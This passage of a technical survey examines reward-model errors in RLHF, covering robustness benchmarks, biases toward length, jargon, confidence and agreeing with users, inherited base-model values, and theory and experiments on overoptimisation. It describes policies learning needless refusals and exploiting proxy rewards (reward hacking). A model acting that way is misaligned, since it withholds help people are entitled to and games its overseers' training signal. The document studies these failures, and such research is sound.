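A reliable reward model should rank two responses the same way after a change that doesn't affect the quality of either. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests this by applying 28 kinds of rewrite to pairs from RewardBench. Some imitate natural variation, such as paraphrases and typing errors. Others are meant to mislead the model, such as adding a "# bad" comment after every line of the correct code.

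When researchers rewrote the test examples, ten leading reward models often lost a lot of accuracy, and some rewrites pushed models below chance. The clearest case is mathematics, where every correct solution in RewardBench puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and every wrong solution puts it under an "# Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from over 95% to as low as 73%, so high scores on the original pairs had depended partly on an incidental difference in formatting.

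The rewrites also changed how the models ranked against each other. Among the seven of the ten models that output a score, the most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 rewrites. The probe isolates dependence on surface form, but it doesn't show whether that dependence comes from the preference data or the base model.

Wu and colleagues also tried a remedy. They trained a reward model on the ratings in HelpSteer2 and added a penalty for scoring a response differently from its paraphrase:

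loss = (score − rating)² + α × (score − score of paraphrase)²

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows accuracy on the original pairs and then on the rewritten ones.

| Part of RewardBench | Standard training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

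Training only on paraphrases also helped with very different rewrites. But on safety, the penalty made the model less accurate even on the rewritten pairs, and its accuracy dropped less only because it started lower. This may be because HelpSteer2 has no examples specifically about safety. Each reward model also picked the best of 64 responses, which were either judged directly or used as training examples. A language-model judge preferred the results from the model with the penalty in up to 59% of comparisons.

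### Length, lists and jargon

People may reasonably care whether an answer is long or uses a list, so a change in score after such a rewrite isn't necessarily a mistake. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared reward models with human votes on the same rewritten pairs. A language model rewrote a response to exaggerate one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness), then produced a second rewrite without it, so that both versions had been rewritten by the model. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

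The four reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. For lists, they disagreed on only about 13%, because people liked lists too.

All four models were trained on Skywork, a public dataset. In the 2,500 Skywork pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one response contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The trained models preferred jargon much more strongly. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated with being chosen at +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people. The fault seems to start as a slight bias in the labels that training amplifies.

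To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the chosen response is preferred to a version of the rejected one with an added feature, such as extra jargon. They report that the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the biggest improvements for vagueness (23 points) and jargon (17 points). But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had favoured lists and flattery no more often than people did, so the new pairs overcorrected.

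Something similar has happened with length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They paired a wrong answer with a right one that was either concise, at about 170 words, or padded to about 480. A model released in 2023 picked the right answer much more often when that answer was padded. Several recent models picked it less often when it was padded, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above it. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and evidently overcorrected.

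### Confidence and agreement

Anthropic's 2022 reward model made three confident mistakes on hand-written comparisons. In each, as in the example about American elections, it scored a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. The test does not isolate the cause, because the responses differed in content as well as in confidence. The labels are a plausible source, since Anthropic's crowdworkers rarely checked facts and tended to mark down answers that expressed uncertainty.

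Fein and colleagues isolated the effect of confidence by keeping the answer fixed and adding an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the correct answer carried this hedge and the wrong one didn't, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. The problem Anthropic saw in three examples was therefore still present in leading models four years later.

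The researchers also tested whether a reward model would side with a mistaken user. They kept only questions that the model got right on its own, then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

As a remedy, Fein and colleagues edited the models' internal representations. To find the direction that encodes hedging, they took the difference between the average representations of hedged and direct answers. They then removed that component before the model computed its score. This reduced the penalty for hedging in every model, and a similar edit reduced the effects of length. With all the edits combined, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. But when the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, the length edit raised accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Editing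 also did not solve the problem of agreeing with users, because edits that reduced agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks.

Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama policy against one of these recent reward models, with a penalty for length. The policy's answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open factual questions. Neither problem appeared without the penalty. The researchers prove that no score computed on a fixed set of comparisons can always distinguish a bias that is gone from one that has moved elsewhere. They also reviewed 30 published works on such remedies and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved. A better or unchanged RewardBench score is therefore not enough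 to show that a remedy worked.

### What comes from the base model

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This meant they didn't have to choose which responses to test. A token is a word or a fragment of text, and each vocabulary has between about 128,000 and 256,000 of them.

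Two reward models from the same developer ranked tokens very differently. The one built on Google's Gemma put "love" near the top and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The one built on Meta's Llama put "freedom" first, and most of its lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of code.

To compare the models with people, the team used about 7,500 things and concepts from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two items they rank higher. The average Kendall correlation between a model's ranking and the human one was 0.29, which means the two put a random pair of items in the same order about 65% of the time. Between two models the average was 0.55, or about 78% of pairs, so models disagreed with each other on more than a fifth of pairs even though they all answered the same question. The models' disagreement with people isn't an error rate, because the site's users are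 not a representative sample and they saw pictures as well as words.

Some differences between the models' rankings and people's look like side effects of harmlessness training. "Black people" came about 200th in the human ranking and about 6,600th in the models' average. Christian and colleagues suggest that the names of minority groups appear disproportionately in rejected, unsafe responses, so reward models learn to give the names themselves lower scores. That would be a fault in the mix of training examples, but the study did not test this by changing the data.

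A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), did isolate the effect of the base model. Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "family". The difference remained when the researchers trained their own reward models on both bases with identical preference data and settings, so the preference labels cannot have caused it. The two language models already differed in the probabilities they gave these words before any preference training.

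More preference data narrowed the gap. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring Llama and Gemma close together, but a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. The threshold may differ for other values and larger models. For scale, Anthropic's red-teaming data has 44,000 comparisons.

Inherited preferences can also reduce the benefit of training separate reward models. The borrowed helpfulness and harmlessness scorers were trained on different comparisons, but both started from GPT-2 large, so they may share errors that neither set of labels contains.

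## Theory: how an error in one reward model changes the front

Mislabelled pairs, a taste for refusals and values inherited from a base model all reach the policy in the same form, as errors in a score. For each objective,

learned score = true reward + error

The error can differ from response to response and need not be random. A harmlessness model that overrates refusals, for example, has a positive error on every refusal. The same equation holds for a whole policy when each term is averaged over the policy's responses to a set of prompts.

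### Three policies and one faulty scorer

Suppose a developer is choosing among three policies. The helpfulness model is perfect. The harmlessness model has a single fault, a bonus for refusing harmless requests like the one that models trained only on red-teaming data seem to give. The bonus adds 0.3 to the average score of a policy that refuses everything. With a weight w on harmlessness, the scores are:

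| Policy | Helpfulness | True harmlessness | Learned harmlessness | Combined learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 − 0.6w |
| Decline only harmful requests | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Refuse everything | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.1 + 1.1w |

The true front consists of the first two policies. Refusing everything is no safer than declining only harmful requests, and it is 0.8 less helpful. But its learned harmlessness score is the highest of the three, so no other policy dominates it and it joins the measured front.

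Answering everything scores highest at weights below about 0.17, declining only harmful requests scores highest from there to about 0.73, and refusing everything scores highest above that. A cautious developer who sets the weight at 0.75 therefore loses 0.8 in helpfulness and gains no harmlessness, even though the helpfulness model has no errors. The fault also makes the front look better, raising its hypervolume from 0.85 to 0.88, measured from a reference point at (0, 0).

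### The worst case

How much can such errors cost at most? Suppose that, for every policy the developer might end up with, the average error on objective m lies between −b_m and b_m. Let B be the weighted sum of these limits, with the same weights as in the combined score. Call the policy with the highest combined learned score "chosen" and the one with the highest combined true reward "best". Then:

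- true(chosen) ≥ learned(chosen) − B
- learned(chosen) ≥ learned(best)
- learned(best) ≥ true(best) − B

Together these give true(chosen) ≥ true(best) − 2B, so the loss in weighted true reward is at most twice the weighted sum of the error limits. The same bound holds with a KL penalty if both totals include it.

The three policies show that this bound can be exact. Subtracting 0.15 from every harmlessness score leaves the choice of policy unchanged and turns the errors of 0, 0 and 0.3 into −0.15, −0.15 and 0.15. The limit on the harmlessness error is then 0.15, so the bound is 0.3w. At w = 0.73, where the choice switches to refusing everything, the bound is 0.22. The actual loss there is 0.8 in helpfulness multiplied by its weight of 0.27, which is also 0.22.

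The bound covers only the weighted total. Helpfulness falls by 0.8 here, but the total reflects little of that fall because helpfulness has a low weight. The limits b_m must also hold for every policy that training could reach, including policies that write text no annotator saw, and accuracy on a test set does not establish such limits.

### Small errors under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(score/β) and rescales. An ideal policy would be trained on the true rewards with the same weights and β. The learned and true combined scores differ by the weighted error δ, the sum of each reward model's error times its weight. The policy trained on the learned scores therefore has the ideal policy's probabilities multiplied by e^(δ/β) and rescaled.

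When δ/β is small, e^(δ/β) is close to 1 + δ/β. After rescaling, each response's probability changes by a factor of about 1 + (δ − average δ)/β. Multiplying that change by the true reward on objective k and summing over responses gives:

change in objective k ≈ covariance(true reward k, δ) / β

The covariance is over the ideal policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. It is negative if the errors tend to favour responses that are worse on objective k. Since δ includes every model's error, a mistake in the harmlessness model can lower true helpfulness. An exact version follows from a theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) about training on one reward and measuring the result with another.

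For example, a harmless question might have two possible responses, an answer with a helpfulness of 1 and a refusal with a helpfulness of 0. Both are equally harmless, and the ideal policy refuses 20% of the time. The harmlessness model scores the refusal 0.3 too high and has a weight of 0.5, so δ is 0.15 for the refusal and 0 for the answer. The covariance between δ and helpfulness under the ideal policy is therefore −0.15 × 0.2 × 0.8, or −0.024.

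| β | Approximate change in helpfulness | Exact change | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.024 | −0.025 | 23% |
| 0.5 | −0.048 | −0.052 | 25% |
| 0.1 | −0.240 | −0.328 | 53% |

A weaker penalty magnifies the same error, and the approximation understates the damage once the error is large compared with β.

A small error changes any single objective more than it lowers the total that training should maximise, which is weighted true reward minus the KL penalty. This total falls by only about the variance of δ divided by 2β, so halving the error halves the change in helpfulness but cuts the fall in the total to a quarter. In the example, with β = 0.5, weighted helpfulness falls by 0.026 but the total falls by only 0.004, because the policy also stays closer to its starting model. Small errors therefore mostly move a policy to a different trade-off from the one requested, while larger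 errors push it well below the front.

These formulas assume that training finds the exact optimum. In tests on summarisation and safety, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO and two other common algorithms fell well short of it, while best-of-n sampling came close. For ordinary reinforcement learning, the covariance therefore predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

### A wrong scale

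Suppose the harmlessness model ranks every response correctly, but all its scores are twice as large as they should be. A developer who weights both objectives at 0.5 is then maximising 0.5 × helpfulness + 1.0 × harmlessness. Dividing by 1.5 so that the weights again add up to one gives 0.33 and 0.67. In general, multiplying the harmlessness scores by c turns a weight of w into:

actual weight = cw / (1 − w + cw)

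In the three-policy example, with a correct scale and no bonus for refusals, a harmlessness weight of 0.1 selects the policy that answers everything. Doubling the harmlessness scores raises the actual weight to 0.18, which selects the policy that declines harmful requests instead. Under a KL penalty, the doubling also moves the policy further from its starting model. With equal weights, it makes the combined score 1.5 times too large, which has the same effect as dividing β by 1.5.

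Pairwise accuracy cannot detect this error, but checking calibration can, if the labels are a representative sample of people's choices. A developer who trains policies across the whole range of weights will still find much the same front, but each point will be matched to the wrong weight. The error matters most when someone picks a single weight to reflect how much each objective should count, or copies a weight from a project that used a different reward model.

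A scale error that varies between prompts is worse than a constant one. If harmlessness scores are double what they should be on medical questions and correct elsewhere, a policy trained with equal weights will give up two units of helpfulness for one unit of harmlessness on medical questions, but only one unit elsewhere. Being slightly less cautious on medical questions and slightly more cautious elsewhere could then raise average helpfulness without changing average harmlessness, so the policy is no longer on the true front.

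### A wrong zero point

Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores, so Liu and colleagues treat the scores as meaningful only relative to one another unless a convention sets the zero. Relative scores are enough to compare policies by a weighted sum, because adding a constant to every harmlessness score changes every policy's combined score by the same amount.

A threshold depends on absolute scores, not only on how policies compare. Suppose the developer wants the most helpful policy whose harmlessness is at least 0.8. With correct scores, that is the policy that declines only harmful requests. If the reward model adds 0.5 to every harmlessness score, the policy that answers everything appears to score 0.9, so it meets the threshold and is chosen as the most helpful. If the reward model instead subtracts 0.2 from every score, no policy meets the threshold. If it also gives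 the bonus for needless refusals, only the policy that refuses everything does.

The safety cut-off in Llama 2 and the cost limit in Safe RLHF both depend on a zero point in this way. Newer methods also use thresholds. For example, the MOPO algorithm in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) maximises one objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. A threshold on the win rate against a fixed reference response would be safer than one on a raw score, because a win rate depends only on score differences.

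Rules that protect the weakest objective have the same problem. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) studies a family of such rules. The most extreme one ranks policies by their lowest score. With correct scores, the policy that declines only harmful requests ranks first, with a lowest score of 0.9. If the helpfulness model scores every response 0.6 too low, that policy's lowest score drops to 0.3. The policy that answers everything then ranks first, because it scores 0.4 on both objectives. Xiong and Singh avoid the ambiguity by assuming a known base policy with a known average reward on each objective.

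### Choosing the best by noisy scores

Even errors that average out to zero make a measured front look too good, because the front consists of the policies with the highest scores, and those tend to be the ones with errors that raised their scores. If ten equally good policies have independent, normally distributed errors in their average scores, the top score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high, and with a hundred policies about 2.5.

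With two objectives, noise can make it look as if there is a trade-off when there is none. Suppose ten policies have the same true reward on each objective, and the errors on the two objectives are independent. The expected number of policies that no other policy dominates on measured rewards is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9. A plot of the measured front would typically show about three policies in a descending line, as if they traded helpfulness for harmlessness.

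Errors in reward scores can distort comparisons between methods that supply different numbers of points. A single policy that reads its weights from the prompt can supply a hundred points with little extra compute, while training one policy per weight may supply only eleven. The first method then has more chances of getting a score that is too high by luck, which can increase its hypervolume.

Some of the noise comes from the choice of test prompts. A developer can remove the bias this causes by selecting policies on one set of prompts and reporting their scores on another. The bias from the reward model's own errors remains, because the model overrates the same kinds of response on new prompts, and removing it requires a scorer with different errors.

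### When a policy can exploit an error

Most published theorems on imperfect rewards concern one true reward and one learned substitute, usually called a proxy. They extend to a weighted sum of rewards because the sum is itself a single reward, but they then apply only to the total, not to the separate objectives.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse outcome strictly above a better one. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

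Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies includes every small adjustment of some policy's probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives them all the same value. With a finite set of policies, other unhackable proxies always exist.

The three-policy example shows why. At a weight of 0.5, the true totals are 0.70 for answering everything, 0.90 for declining only harmful requests and 0.50 for refusing everything. The bonus raises the total for refusing everything to 0.65, which leaves the order unchanged, so the proxy is unhackable for these three policies. A fourth policy could choose at random for each conversation, declining only harmful requests 45% of the time and refusing everything 55% of the time. Its true total is 0.68, which is worse than the 0.70 for answering everything, but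 its learned total is 0.76, so the proxy ranks it above answering everything.

Language models can vary continuously, so any learned reward that is not a perfect copy will almost certainly be hackable in this sense. But Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked, since training may never encounter the pair of policies that the learned reward ranks wrongly. In the example, the best policy still has the highest learned score at a weight of 0.5.

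### Leaving an objective out

Leaving an objective out amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, but the proxy covers only some of them. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so more of one eventually means less of another.

Their first theorem shows that if optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, lowering it would free resources that could be spent on an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy's score, so the optimisation could not have finished.

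That can be an acceptable trade-off, but the second theorem shows that, roughly, overall utility will eventually fall below any chosen level if two conditions hold. The first is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The second is that people can't keep their utility above a fixed level while some attribute goes to an extreme. In one example, the designers of a content recommender reward advertising revenue and the quality of engagement, but not diversity or the community's well-being, and utility rises at first and then falls.

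A front drawn for helpfulness and harmlessness could fail to show a similar loss in truthfulness. However, the theorems describe optimisation without limit, and a KL penalty or early stopping keeps training well short of that. Utility also cannot fall without limit if every reward is bounded. In practice, it matters more that early gains can be real even when an objective is missing, so a good start doesn't show that the list of objectives is complete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that utility can keep rising if people update the proxy at intervals.

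### Rare errors, correlated errors and distance from the starting model

The KL penalty should limit how far a policy can exploit an error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether it does depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. When the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from that model.

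When a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average score by making very high-scoring responses slightly more common. Giving responses that score above t a total probability of c/t adds about c to the average score, however large t is. As t grows, the change in probability becomes so small that the KL divergence it causes approaches zero. If the high scores come from errors, the true reward need not rise at all. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit, as long as the true reward is itself light-tailed and has no upper limit.

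Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average score, very little for a KL divergence of about 13. The reassuring theorem requires independence as well as light tails. A fault such as overrating refusals violates independence, because refusals differ systematically in true helpfulness.

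This theorem is about one reward, but it extends to several. If one model's errors are heavy-tailed and everything else is light-tailed, the combined score is heavy-tailed whenever that model's weight is above zero. Reducing the model's weight therefore doesn't remove the problem, but capping its scores does.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a milder assumption, that the proxy has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward on the starting model's responses. They measure how far a policy has moved by the *chi-squared divergence* χ², the average ratio of new to old probability over the new policy's responses, minus 1. With gains counted in standard deviations of each reward under the starting model, they prove that:

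true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)) / ρ

Suppose ρ is 0.8, the scores follow a normal distribution, and the new policy keeps only the higher-scoring half of the starting model's responses. Each of these responses is now twice as probable as before, so χ² is 1. The proxy gain is 0.8, and the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25. If the policy keeps only the top 5%, the proxy gain rises to about 2.1, but χ² is 19 and the formula no longer guarantees any true gain. The true reward may still have risen, since the formula gives only a lower limit.

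Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising χ² divergence instead of KL divergence, because the χ² penalty is much larger for responses that the starting model would hardly ever write. Their bound also applies to a weighted sum of rewards, but it may not guarantee anything about the individual rewards. If harmlessness has most of the weight and conflicts with helpfulness, the combined score can correlate negatively with helpfulness, and the bound does not cover that case.

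What is the least that an error could cost? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, answer this for a single reward and methods that sample responses from a fixed model. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the starting model's responses, and let C equal χ² + 1 for the policy one would like to match. For any method, they show, there is some true reward and some reward model with that error for which the loss is at least:

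¼ × √C × ε

The result holds when C is at least 16. If the desired policy produces only the best 1 in 400 of the starting model's responses, C is 400, and an error of 0.1 can cause a loss of 0.5. The loss grows as the desired responses become rarer, even if the average error stays the same.

A bound of the same form holds for several objectives. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy's average error on an objective is at most √C times that objective's root-mean-square error. Substituting this into the three-line proof shows that the loss is at most 2√C times the weighted sum of the root-mean-square errors, for any choice among policies whose value of C stays within the limit. Points on the front far from the starting model are therefore the least trustworthy, even if every reward model does well on ordinary responses.

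Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n sampling gets worse once n is too large, and propose an alternative, based on a χ² penalty, that avoids this. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that, as selection by a proxy grows stronger, the true reward either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. The only stated assumption about the true reward is that it is bounded, which seems too weak to support this conclusion. If responses get better, then worse, then better again as their proxy scores rise, the true reward can turn more than once as selection grows stronger. Even if helpfulness and harmlessness each have a single peak, helpfulness may peak earlier, so the same stopping point may not suit both.

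### What averaging reward models can fix

One common remedy is an *ensemble*, which averages the scores of several reward models for the same objective. Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain when it works. They first show that, for one objective and a fixed prompt, the loss in true reward from training on a proxy is at most a constant times the product of the true reward's standard deviation and the proxy's root-mean-square error.

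In the worst case, the constant is e^(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest absolute score that either reward gives. For scores between −1 and 1, that is about 7 when β = 1 and about 5 billion when β = 0.1. The bound is therefore of little use for estimating the damage under a weak penalty, but it does show that the loss vanishes as the error goes to zero.

Averaging the scores of n reward models drawn independently from the same training process brings the trained policy closer to the one that the process's average score would produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so using four times as many models halves it. As n grows, the policy approaches the ideal one if the models' errors average to zero, but if the models share a bias, it approaches the policy that the bias favours.

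In the three-policy example, suppose ten harmlessness models are trained on the same red-teaming data and give bonuses for needless refusals that vary around 0.3. Their average bonus will be close to 0.3, so refusing everything will still score highest when the harmlessness weight is above about 0.73. An eleventh model trained on the same data would change little, but one trained on data that includes good answers to alarming-sounding questions could lower the average. Starting from different base models might also help, because preference models inherit much from them.

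### Guarantees written for several objectives

Some theorems address the front itself, but their assumptions exclude most of the errors described above. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025), for instance, proves that its training method, PAMA, converges to a Pareto stationary point if rewards are bounded. At such a point, no small change to the policy's parameters improves every objective at once. This condition is necessary but not sufficient for the policy to be on the front. The guarantee applies to the scores supplied to the algorithm, even if those scores are wrong. In the three-policy example, the policy that refuses everything is on the measured front, so even a perfect optimiser could end there.

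Xiong and Singh's analysis does include learning a separate reward for each objective. They prove that their method's total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of rounds of data collection, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. The proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that each true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, an assumption they describe as purely theoretical. Under those conditions, more data eventually removes the errors. More data would not remove a habit that all the annotators share, because the method would learn it as if it were the true reward.

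An earlier result allows developers to combine policies instead of scores. If each policy is the exact optimum for one objective under the same KL penalty, the optimal policy for a weighted sum of the objectives has probabilities proportional to the product of the separate policies' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. This saves training but doesn't protect against reward errors, because the product contains the same factor e^(δ/β) as a policy trained directly on the combined score.

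*Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) gives bounds on the number of comparisons needed to recover a front. For d objectives, it states that a number proportional to d × log(1/δ)/ε² is enough, and that no method can manage with fewer than about d/ε². Here the tolerance ε is the permitted error in the front, and δ is now the permitted chance of failure. By either formula, halving the tolerance requires four times as many comparisons.

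The proof as written supports a weaker result. Bounding the error in the estimated loss by ε′ takes a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε′². The error in the weights is then at most proportional to √ε′, so the proof sets ε′ to ε². The number of comparisons is therefore proportional to 1/ε⁴, and halving the tolerance ε would take sixteen times as many. The stated rate is plausible, because standard theory gives it for well-behaved logistic regression, but proving it requires a sharper argument.

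Cherukuri and Lala's method takes each option's true value on every objective as known and learns only how people weigh the objectives against one another. In the three-policy example, it would start with the correct helpfulness and harmlessness columns and estimate w. The bound therefore doesn't cover the number of comparisons a developer needs to train accurate reward models.

In their analysis, the number of policies needed to cover the front once the weights are known grows roughly as 1/ε^(d−1), where ε is the tolerance and d is the number of objectives. Ignoring constants, a tolerance of 0.1 requires about 10 policies for two objectives and 1,000 for four.

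## Experiments that train on one scorer and test with another

Training raises a policy's score on the reward model it is trained against, whether or not people would like the new responses better, so that score is poor evidence of progress. Researchers get better evidence by training against one reward model and scoring the result with another. If both scores rise, the improvement is probably real, but if the training score keeps rising while the other stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting an error in the first reward model.

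Each score is the true reward plus an error, so if both scorers use the same scale, then on average over a policy's responses:

training score − test score = training scorer's own error − test scorer's own error

Subtracting one scorer's score from the other's cancels out the true reward, along with any error the scorers share. If two harmlessness models both overrate needless refusals by 0.3, their scores for a policy that refuses everything will match, and the comparison will miss the error. A gap can also come from a fault in the test scorer. How much the test reveals therefore depends on where the test scorer comes from.

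| Second scorer | Errors the test can reveal | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the other half of the same data | Accidents of one half of the data | Habits of the annotators |
| A gold reward model that also labelled the training data | Mistakes in learning from those labels | Anything the gold model gets wrong |
| A reward model from another developer | Errors the other developer did not reproduce | Faults common to both |

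### One reward model at a time

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first kind of test in 2022. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave the policies higher average scores than the test model did. Larger reward models were more robust than small ones. The KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.001, so it did very little to keep the policies near their starting point. Bai and colleagues warn that the test is not conclusive because both reward models may fail in the same way, and both halves of the data did come from the same crowdworkers.

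Gao and colleagues measured the decline more exactly in the same year, using a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label the data for smaller ones. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score closely followed:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

The constants α and β depend on the smaller reward model. With illustrative values of 1 and 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses, and falls back to zero when d is 4. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets. Larger reward models gave higher peak gold scores. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score that a policy reached at a given divergence, so in these runs it had much the same effect as stopping training early.

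Combining several reward models might reduce the effect of any one model's errors. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same gold-labelled data with different random seeds. They then optimised a cautious combination of the scores, either the lowest of the five or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n sampling, this almost eliminated over-optimisation as measured by the gold score, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With PPO, it reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented the gold score from declining.

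This was a favourable test, because a gold model applies one consistent rule and random label errors favour no particular style. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward model errors but do not eliminate it. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in their fine-tuning seed. But all the members could still share a bias. Policies trained for helpfulness drifted towards answering in lists, and no member of the ensemble penalised this.

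#### Does accuracy predict a good policy?

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each with a different share of its training labels flipped, and trained a policy on each. Every reward model served as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the possible gain the policy achieved by dividing the rise in gold score from training on the other model by the rise from training on the gold model itself.

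Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this measure for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. In a linear fit, accuracy accounted for about 57% of the variation for best-of-n sampling and 41% for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. All ten reward models differed only through random label flips, so none had learned a particular bias toward length or refusals from its labels. The link between accuracy and policy quality may well be weaker among reward models with such biases.

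The choice of test pairs also affected how well accuracy predicted a policy's performance. For PPO, Wen and colleagues got better predictions from pairs that set a very good response against a middling one. That makes sense, because a policy under strong optimisation mostly writes responses near the top of the range. Accuracy on safety prompts predicted how the PPO policies did on ordinary chat better than accuracy on chat prompts did, with a correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.35.

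*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the gap. It proves that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy usually writes, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. A less accurate reward model that spreads the scores further apart can therefore produce a better policy in the same number of steps. The spread also depends on the policy, so the reward model that works best for training one policy may work poorly for another.

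Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues reached a compatible result in experiments with their benchmark, RewardBench 2 (2025). A reward model's score on the benchmark was a good predictor of its performance in best-of-n sampling. A high score was not enough for PPO, where reward models did better when they came from the same base model as the policy. Most of the work on fronts uses the two GPT-2 scorers to train a Llama policy, so the scorers and the policy come from different base models.

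### Limits that move when scores are combined

With a single reward model, a developer could find the score at which quality peaks and stop training there. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this works with two reward models. The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model to continue everyday dialogues, using one score for overlap with a reference reply and another for matching the intended kind of reply. They measured quality with a separate set of text-quality metrics.

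Each score had a point beyond which raising it made the replies worse. That point shifted when the researchers optimised both scores together, because the two were correlated. For example, if both scorers partly reward length, training on either one lengthens the replies. Training on both therefore makes them too long sooner, while each score on its own still looks moderate.

Moskovitz and colleagues therefore looked for the best pair of values jointly. They then used Lagrange multipliers, as Safe RLHF does for its cost limit, to hold each score near its value instead of pushing it higher. A developer tracing a Pareto front can't measure a safe maximum for the harmlessness score once and reuse it at every weight, because the maximum may differ from one weight to the next. It may also change if someone adds a third objective.

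### What happened when researchers re-scored whole fronts

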